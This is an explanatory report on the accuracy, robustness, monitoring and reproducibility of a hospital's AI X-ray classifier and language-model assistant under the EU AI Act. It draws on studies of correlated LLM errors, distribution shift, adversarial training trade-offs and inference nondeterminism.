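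*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different language models' mistakes are, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models in the first collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

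The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not show how often that happened, so it is a different quantity from the correlation of 0.6 in the example. In a third test, which is closer to the example, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and compared a sample of the ratings with those of people. They estimate a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating would count as an error for both models.

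Buying from different companies helped only a little. After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than two models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. A second supplier therefore protects well against a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, but much less against shared mistakes. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that bought the two best products could therefore find their errors less independent than those of two mediocre products, though it would also have fewer errors.

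Other tests have also found that language models share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, there would probably have been no such questions, even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the 160.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

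None of these tests involved X-rays, but two lung classifiers could easily share mistakes for similar reasons. Their vendors may have trained them on the same public collections of images, with the same labelling errors, and some X-rays are hard for any reader. Before paying for the second classifier, the hospital should measure the overlap by running both on a few thousand of its own X-rays with known diagnoses and counting how many both get wrong.

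### Fixed rules, safe stops and confidence thresholds

A fallback that works differently from the model is less likely to share its errors. One option is a short list of fixed rules, which can't interpret a lung image but can be used to decide which patients should wait. While the classifier is off, the hospital could give priority to patients who are coughing up blood and take the rest in order of arrival. For the referral assistant, a program that copies the "urgent" box from a standard form would do part of the job. It would miss an urgent case whenever the referring doctor forgot to tick the box, but those omissions have little to do with which cases a language model gets wrong.

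Another option is a safe stop. Recital 75 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it meets certain anomalies or leaves "predetermined boundaries". What counts as safe depends on the task. If the classifier stops and the viewer shows no flag, a radiologist may assume the classifier has cleared the X-ray, so the viewer has to show clearly that there is no result. The stop only prevents a wrong answer, and someone still has to read the X-ray.

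The system also needs a rule for when to hand over a single case. One common method uses the score as a measure of confidence. If s is the score and c is the confidence the hospital requires, the system refers an X-ray to a radiologist whenever

the larger of s and 1 − s is below c

With c = 0.8, the classifier decides on scores of 0.8 or more and 0.2 or less, and refers everything in between to radiologists. Suppose it would make 15 mistakes a day if it decided on all 300 X-rays itself. If 30 X-rays fall in the middle range and nine of the mistakes are among them, six mistakes remain. With c raised to 0.95, it might refer 90 X-rays and leave three mistakes. The radiologists would then read 60 more X-rays to remove only three more mistakes, so at some point the hospital will decide that the extra safety is not worth the time.

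These figures assume that the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes a check on whether confidence scores match actual performance, and a threshold is of little use without that check. Even a classifier that passes can be confidently wrong about images unlike those it was trained on. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner might get a score of 0.02 even though disease is plainly visible, and an attacker can alter an image to aim for such a score. A confidence threshold therefore catches borderline cases well but unfamiliar ones poorly. For unfamiliar cases, the hospital needs a boundary that does not depend on the score, such as a list of scanners on which the vendor has tested the classifier.

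### Endoscopists without their AI

Most of these plans end with a person taking over, and assume the person can still do the job as well as before. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

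The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, so that doctors could get used to the system. This left 795 patients before and 648 after, examined by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

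Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI support may become less attentive without it.

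The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustments. But the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so if anything the rate should have risen.

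The result is harder to interpret because doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. Their skills may have declined, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection for everyone. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

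A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding one to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate seems unlikely. But the AI had not improved these doctors' detection rate while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

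Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If both results are right, doctors may do worse just after losing the AI and recover once they get used to working without it. In that case, the first days of an outage would be the most dangerous, and a department that coped well with a long outage might still do badly in a short one. This is speculative, since neither study measured day-by-day changes or involved radiologists.

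The hospital can test its fallback by adding it to its exercises. It could switch the classifier off one day a month and see how much disease the radiologists find without it. With three diseased X-rays a day, this would produce only 36 cases a year, enough to show a large loss of skill but not a small one. Mixing in old X-rays with known diagnoses would give a clearer result, but it would also give the radiologists more to read on a day when they are already short of time.

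## Why can a secure AI system still be inaccurate?

The hospital needs its fallback plan whenever the classifier becomes unreliable, so someone has to know how often the classifier is right. None of the hospital's security checks measures that. If the hash of the parameter file matches the vendor's every night, nobody has changed the model since its release. But if the model missed one diseased lung in five at release, it will still miss one in five even though the hash matches.

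An integrity check compares a model file with an earlier copy, while an accuracy test compares the classifier's output with the actual state of the patient's lungs. An intruder who replaced the model with a better one would breach integrity but improve accuracy. The IT department can verify a hash without medical knowledge, but to measure accuracy, someone has to establish which patients were ill, and that can take years.

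In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used breast X-rays from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service to test a Google system that reads such images. The system detected 91% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. Its answers stayed the same, but its detection rate fell to 54% when the researchers also counted cancers that came to light over the following 39 months. The first human reader detected 44% by that measure.

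### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and overall accuracy

Suppose the hospital runs the classifier on 10,000 chest X-rays, about a month's work, and 100 of them show the disease. Four measures describe how well it does:

sensitivity = diseased X-rays flagged ÷ all diseased X-rays

specificity = healthy X-rays cleared ÷ all healthy X-rays

precision = diseased X-rays flagged ÷ all X-rays flagged

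overall accuracy = X-rays classified correctly ÷ all X-rays

If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Overall accuracy is 9,500 ÷ 10,000, or 95%. But precision is only 95 ÷ 590, or about 16%, so roughly five out of six flagged patients are healthy. The classifier seldom flags a healthy patient, but there are 99 healthy patients for every sick one, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. A program that never flagged anyone would find no disease, yet its overall accuracy would be higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 healthy patients.

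Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 68% at a prevalence of 10% and 95% at a prevalence of 50%. A vendor that tested its classifier on equal numbers of diseased and healthy lungs could truthfully report 95% on all four measures, even though most of the classifier's flags at the hospital would be wrong.

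Even a small drop in specificity can also greatly increase the number of healthy people who undergo unnecessary tests, as Kelly and colleagues point out. At the hospital, a fall from 95% to 94% would add 99 false alarms to the existing 495, an increase of a fifth.

The hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but it will then flag more healthy patients. Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare classifiers without fixing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased X-ray scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means a good threshold is available, but the hospital may be using a bad one.

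### What the vendor has to declare

A vendor could sell the program that never flags anyone as "99% accurate", so an accuracy figure means little unless the buyer knows how the vendor calculated it. That is a good reason for Article 15(3), as worded on the AI Act Service Desk, to require providers to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" as well as the levels of accuracy. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as letting the provider choose the metric, but the declaration at least shows the hospital which one the vendor chose, so it can ask for sensitivity if that is missing.

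The vendor must give more detail in the technical documentation it prepares for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the vendor to explain why its metrics suit the system, and to state both the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the vendor intends it to be used.

An overall figure can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose 10 of the 100 diseased X-rays are of children, and four of the classifier's five misses are among those 10. Its sensitivity is then about 99% for adults and 60% for children, although the combined figure is still 95%.

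Measuring this takes a lot of data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a study needs 150 to 200 cancers in each group to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. In their own study, one ethnic group of 1,132 women had only 21 positive cases, too few to support a conclusion. If 30 of the hospital's 300 daily X-rays are of children and 1% of those show the disease, the hospital would need 500 days to collect 150 X-rays of children with the disease. The vendor can pool data from many hospitals, so it is better placed to do this than any one customer.

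### When the data changes and the model does not

A classifier that is accurate when a hospital buys it can become inaccurate even if no one alters it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a new scanner produces darker images. In label shift, the disease the classifier detects becomes more or less common. In concept drift, the relationship between the input and the correct answer changes, for instance because doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

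Label shift alone can make a system's results inaccurate. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million patients to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The model is much simpler than an image classifier, but its weights were also learned from training data, from 2016, and then stayed fixed.

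The researchers compared scores from the end of 2016 with scores from the end of 2020, treating the top tenth of patients as flagged. Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimate that there were 18,288 additional false alarms over this period. But the score classified 89.9% of patients correctly in both years, so anyone who monitored only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

Most of the fall in precision seems to have happened because there were fewer cases to find. The share of patients who went into hospital or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, mainly after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The score still flagged a tenth of all patients, so more of the flags had to be false. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the lower prevalence alone would have cut precision to about 15%. Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 inputs had shifted, including the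 use of remote appointments. But retraining the model without the inputs they linked to the drift did not reduce it, which is consistent with lower prevalence being the main cause.

A change in the inputs can instead make a model's threshold wrong without affecting how well it ranks patients. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at 12 London screening sites, where it read 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen the thresholds using older data. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.98, the same as on the older images. The team raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

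The scanner was probably part of the reason. In the older data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer machine and 6.3% of those examined on an earlier model from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that giving each of three devices its own threshold cut the number of flagged images by nearly a third. The hospital might therefore fix some effects of a new scanner by changing the threshold. If the model cannot detect the disease in the new images at any threshold, the vendor will have to retrain it.

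Authorised software updates can also cause a shift. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined ultrasound images from before and after an update and found that some models handled the change well while others generalised poorly. Installing updates promptly is good security practice, but an update that makes a hospital's scanner more secure could also make its classifier less accurate.

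Not every system gets worse with time. An often-quoted study of 128 model-dataset combinations found degradation in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade, and describes degradation as a risk that departments should monitor.

### Feedback loops that hide their own errors

The system itself causes some shifts, through the feedback loops that Article 15(4) covers. A loop can reinforce a classifier's errors and also distort the measurement of its accuracy, which makes the damage hard to see.

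Suppose the hospital sends only flagged patients for a further scan. Those scans confirm 95 cases of disease among the 10,000 X-rays, and the hospital's records list the five missed patients as healthy. If the vendor calculates sensitivity from those records, it gets 95 ÷ 95, or 100%.

Suppose 20 of the 100 diseased lungs had a faint form of the disease, and all five misses were among them. If the vendor retrains the classifier on the hospital's records, the new training data will contain 15 faint cases labelled as diseased and five labelled as healthy. The next version will tend to give faint cases lower scores and might miss eight. Those eight will also enter the records as healthy, so the measured sensitivity will be 92 ÷ 92, again 100%.

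To find the cases the classifier missed, someone has to check patients it cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report on a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has called normal. This sample gives an unbiased estimate of the misses, but it has to be large because so few of the cleared patients are diseased.

A feedback loop can also make a useful system look inaccurate. If a veteran with a high risk score received extra care that kept them out of hospital, the analysis by Kolla and colleagues would count the score as a false alarm. Their figures do not show how often this happened.

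### The gap depends on the metric

The robustness gap, which is accuracy on ordinary data minus accuracy on changed data, can look very different under different accuracy measures. Suppose images from a new scanner are slightly blurred, so the classifier flags fewer patients of every kind. Its sensitivity falls to 60%, while its specificity rises to 96%. On 10,000 X-rays from each scanner, with 100 diseased in each set, the gaps are:

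| Measure | Old scanner | New scanner | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.6% | −0.6 |
| Specificity | 95.0% | 96.0% | −1.0 |
| Precision | 16.1% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 60.0% | 35.0 |

The classifier has slightly higher overall accuracy on the new scanner, but it now misses 40 sick patients instead of five. A vendor could report the overall accuracy in good faith, since many engineers calculate it by default.

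A gap can also be small because performance was poor to begin with. A classifier whose sensitivity falls from 70% to 68% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but the hospital should prefer the second. The program that never flags anyone has a gap of zero on every scanner, as long as the disease stays equally common. The hospital therefore needs both numbers behind the gap and a minimum acceptable level.

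### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that nobody can judge whether a system is robust without first settling which aspect of its performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which change it should withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on what the system is for. In their example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, precision matters most because showing one harmful video is worse than leaving out several harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves might accept many false alerts in return for high sensitivity.

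Two studies of medical image classifiers tested robustness to different kinds of change. One tested a system for detecting kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both reported AUC before and after the change. A good result in the tissue study would not be evidence that the system could handle images from another country. The tuberculosis result is hard to interpret because the American collection also included other lung abnormalities, so the population was not the only thing that changed.

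After reviewing 74 papers and surveying 128 practitioners, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a robustness claim has to identify the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. "The classifier is robust" is therefore too vague, but a hospital can test a claim such as "sensitivity stays at 90% or more on images from the portable scanners listed in the manual".

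The vendor could make a precise claim that is easy to meet by choosing two scanners that produce almost identical images. Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each field of use, with lists of the changes that matter there, partly to limit such choices. They doubt that the general standards planned for the AI Act will be specific enough. More detailed standards would help the hospital, but they would take time to write, and scanner models change often.

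The vendor can test for some changes before any customer encounters them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares models' results on chest X-rays altered to look as if they came from a different scanner with their results on real images from that scanner. The simulated and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, against 0.30 for the best of the simpler tests, which altered the images' sharpness. Agreement on rank order was weaker, at 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Such a test is probably better at predicting whether a new scanner will seriously reduce performance than at predicting which of several similar models will be least affected.

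### Does resistance to attack cost accuracy?

If training a model to resist attackers makes it less accurate on ordinary images, meeting the cybersecurity requirement makes the accuracy requirement harder to meet. Researchers have argued about this trade-off since at least 2019, when Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable for certain kinds of data.

X-rays can illustrate their argument. Suppose one obvious sign, a large shadow, indicates the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, and small alterations cannot hide or create it. Thousands of faint cues in the texture are each barely informative, but together they are right almost every time. An ordinary model learns to use these cues and reaches 99% accuracy. An attacker can then alter every cue slightly so that together they indicate the opposite diagnosis.

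Take a diseased lung that has the shadow and whose cues the attacker has reversed. To the model, it looks exactly like an unaltered healthy lung with a misleading shadow. Misleading shadows or missing ones occur in 5% of ordinary cases. A model with 99% accuracy makes mistakes in at most 1% of all cases, so it can be wrong in at most a fifth of these. In the other four-fifths it follows the cues and ignores the shadow. It will do the same with the attacker's images, where the cues are false, so it can get at most a fifth of them right. The general limit is

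accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary error rate × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is how often the obvious sign is right. Here the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19%. A model that used only the shadow would score 95% with or without an attacker. Resisting the attack therefore costs four points of ordinary accuracy.

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues divided the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that a small change to the input can overturn. Their training method, TRADES, reduces a weighted sum of the two, so an engineer has to decide how much more of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

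Two papers from 2020 reported more encouraging results. Yang and colleagues found that in common image collections, pictures of different things differ by much more than an attacker's small changes. They concluded that a model that is both accurate and resistant should be possible, and that training methods were the reason none had been found. Raghunathan and colleagues traced part of the loss in accuracy to a shortage of data and reduced it by adding unlabelled examples. Neither result contradicts the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns data constructed to produce the conflict. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, although it lists many methods that reduce it.

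The loss of accuracy is larger in practice than most papers suggest, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *VanillaBench* compared 186 attack-resistant image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The resistant models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image collection and the type of attack. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

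Some of this loss of accuracy seems avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the simulated attacks during training for images that were already close to the boundary between two answers. The model resisted attacks about as well as before, and its accuracy on unaltered images improved. Like most of Bunzel's comparisons, their experiments used small everyday pictures, so the results may not apply well to X-rays.

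Medical studies have found smaller losses or none. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports no statistically significant change in a model's ability to judge the quality of CT scans after training against attacks. The task is narrow, and a small loss could have gone undetected. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines training against attacks with training on ordinary variations of the images, and that kept accuracy high on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images.

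The method also handled distribution shift better than the six alternatives tested, so some training can help against both attackers and new scanners. The ordinary variations used in training may account for much of that benefit. Training only against tiny alterations does little to prepare a model for a scanner that darkens the whole image, so the hospital should ask for separate results on each kind of change.

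The usual methods of resisting attack would probably reduce accuracy, but the evidence does not show by how much for chest X-rays. Even a small loss could matter. If resistance to attack lowered the classifier's specificity from 95% to 91%, false alarms on 10,000 X-rays would rise from 495 to 891, and precision would fall below 10%. That might be a poor trade-off for a hospital that accepts images only from its own scanners, but a better one for a service that lets anyone upload an X-ray. Annex IV requires the vendor to document its decisions about such trade-offs, but that record goes into the file for regulators, so the hospital may have to ask for it.

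### Finding attacks by watching accuracy

A successful attack often causes a classifier to give wrong results, just as switching to a new scanner does, so a hospital that monitors its classifier for drift is also checking for some attacks.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of monitoring at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use. Its system sends an alert when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner model or when a measurement falls outside its previous range. Staff also check how often each algorithm runs. The weekly count for two of them dropped to zero because changes elsewhere in the hospital's systems had stopped images from reaching them. The team also noticed a burst of activity from a new user who was clicking on the wrong algorithm's results by mistake. None of this was malicious, but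 an intruder who diverted images or took over an account could have set off the same checks.

One of the clinic's tools is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements. For the X-ray classifier, these could be the average brightness of older images and of this week's. At every brightness level x, the test compares the share of images below that level in each set, and then takes the largest difference:

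D = largest value of |share of older images below x − share of new images below x|

If a new scanner or an attacker makes half of this week's images darker than any before, D will be at least 0.5 and the alert will go off. But if an attacker alters only one of the week's 2,100 X-rays, D can change by at most 1 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.0005, which is too small to distinguish from normal week-to-week variation.

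The number of flags is an even simpler signal and is available immediately. Kelly and colleagues used it in London because the women's final diagnoses were not yet known. It is better for detecting false alarms than missed disease. The hospital's classifier flags about 18 X-rays a day, 15 of them false alarms. If the false alarms doubled, the radiologists would notice within a day or two. But if the classifier started missing every diseased lung, the daily total would fall only from 18 to 15. The total normally varies by about four, so distinguishing that fall from chance would take more than a week.

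Attacks on confidentiality, such as copying the parameters, change no result, so no accuracy test will reveal them.

When monitoring raises an alarm, someone still has to find the cause. At Mayo Clinic, the team learned why one of its algorithms had stopped running only after contacting the MRI technologists, who said the description attached to the images had changed.

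## Why is reproducibility a requirement of its own?

One way to look for the cause of a wrong result is to run the system again on the same input. Suppose a patient's X-ray scored 0.48 in March, just below the threshold of 0.5, and a scan in October shows that she had the disease. The hospital runs the stored X-ray through the classifier again and gets 0.61. Somebody may have changed the image, the model or the settings, or the classifier may give a different score every time. If the score varies every time, the hospital can conclude very little from the new one. An accuracy figure would not rule this out, because a classifier can be right 95% of the time and still give different results for the same X-ray.

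### Repeating, rebuilding and confirming

A result can be reproducible in several senses. The hospital can repeat a run by putting the same X-ray through the same model with the same settings. An engineer can retrain the model from the vendor's data and code. Another research group can confirm a finding, such as the vendor's claim of 95% sensitivity, by testing it with its own patients and methods.

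A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the vendor has lost the order in which its training program read the images, nobody can rebuild the classifier exactly, though it may still give identical scores on every run. A research group might confirm the 95% figure with a very different model. Only independent confirmation gives much evidence that the claim is true.

In its 2019 guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks that experiments be repeatable under the same conditions, which mostly means repeating a run. This could include rebuilding a model, if the experiment is the training itself, but not independent confirmation, in which a second group deliberately changes the conditions. In its 2020 checklist, the group asks developers whether they have tested which conditions affect reproducibility and documented how they verify it. A developer could answer yes to both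 and still have a system whose results don't repeat exactly.

### Steady performance is a different demand

Article 15 of the AI Act requires only that systems "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This refers to a system's overall level of performance, which can be consistent even when individual results are not reproducible, and vice versa.

Suppose two versions of the classifier each detect disease in 90 of the same 100 patients with diseased lungs. Performance is consistent, because sensitivity is 90% both times, but if the versions miss entirely different patients, 20 of the 100 get a different answer after the update. Now suppose the hospital keeps one version, which gives every stored X-ray the same score on every run, but its sensitivity falls to 60% on a new scanner. The classifier is still perfectly repeatable, even though its performance varies between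 scanners.

Nolte and colleagues think some variation is unavoidable because starting weights are random and data is sampled, and they want standards to specify how much is acceptable. But random starting weights introduce variation only when the vendor trains a new version, so they don't justify day-to-day variation in a fixed model's scores.

Some engineers read the Act as requiring something closer to repeatability. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, among the ways to support Article 15(1), because they give the program a consistent environment to run in. A container would help the hospital repeat a run, but it would not help with the new scanner.

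Even without a legal duty, the vendor has a practical reason to want repeatable runs. If measured sensitivity moves by three points whenever engineers rerun the same test, they can't tell whether a two-point fall since last month is real.

### Two trainings, two classifiers

The random initial parameters and the shuffled order of the training images usually depend on a seed, a number from which the computer generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. With a different seed, gradient descent takes a different route and ends with different parameters, even if the data and code are the same.

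Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, measured how much a patient's prediction can change when a model is retrained. They trained CheXNet, a model that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, with 50 different seeds. Each run started from the same pre-trained model, so the seed changed only the order of the training data. For a typical X-ray, the highest of the 50 predicted probabilities was still about 12 times the lowest. One version might have given a patient a 4% chance of disease and another 48%. The AUC on a large test set did not fully reflect this variation, so a vendor that compared only the AUCs could think the versions were interchangeable.

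Averaging the predictions of ten models cut the variation by nearly 70%, from 0.543 to 0.169 as a share of the average prediction. That is about what one would expect if the models varied independently, since averaging ten independent results divides their spread by the square root of ten:

0.543 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.172

The price is ten calculations for every X-ray.

Some models are much more sensitive to the seed than others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four chest X-ray models, each fine-tuned with three new seeds and tested on 3,000 images. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 or less for two models, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's average AUC was 0.579 over the new seeds, compared with 0.616 for the original seed. The vendor therefore has to measure how much the seed affects its own model, and should compare individual patients' scores as well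 as the AUC.

### Temperature

The language model in the hospital's referral assistant also has a source of variation each time it runs. It gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens

It then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, which sets how often less likely tokens get picked. Suppose the only candidates are "urgent", with a score of 2, and "routine", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the assistant writes "urgent" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The same letter should then always produce the same answer, but the answers often differ.

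### Rounding and server load

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. On an ordinary computer, the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A computer stores numbers in binary with a limited number of digits. It can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write out one third exactly in decimals, so it rounds, and it rounds again after each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the intermediate sums that it rounds.

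An error in the sixteenth decimal place would rarely matter, but language models often use a format called BF16, which saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. For example, it rounds 1.00012 to 1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains that the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. Each processor core can carry out whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and then add up the partial results. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The assistant might give "urgent" a slightly different score at 3 a.m. than at noon. If "urgent" and "routine" are almost tied, this difference can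 change which word the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large language model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the variation at that point was not an error.

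The team then replaced the programs that do the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect accuracy. They ran four fairly small language models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 percentage points on 30 competition mathematics problems, which is less than three answers. On 500 problems, it was only about 1 point, but the wording of more than 90% of the answers still differed somewhere between set-ups.

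Only 2.2% of the answers differed with FP32, a format that keeps about seven significant digits. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also built a compromise that stores parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. They did not test very large models.

The two teams disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of sums to parallel threads, whose scheduling can vary. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation but rejects it as incomplete, because a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. Yuan and colleagues' experiment fits either explanation, since it compared different set-ups rather than repeating one under a changing load. The batch-size explanation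 is more useful to a hospital using a shared server because it identifies something the operator can fix.

According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), programs that remove the effect of batch size still give results that depend on the type of processor. An investigator who repeats a run on newer hardware may therefore get a different answer, even with careful records.

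Rounding should matter much less for the X-ray classifier, which does one calculation per image and doesn't generate a series of words over which a small difference can grow. Rounding might change a score from 0.4999 to 0.5001, which affects only a patient right at the threshold.

### Agents that take different paths

An AI agent takes many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones, so small differences have more chances to grow. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on every problem. The best and worst scores from the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not help; one agent's score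 still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A buyer who saw only the 34.4% average would not know that more than half of those successes were on problems the agent failed on other attempts.

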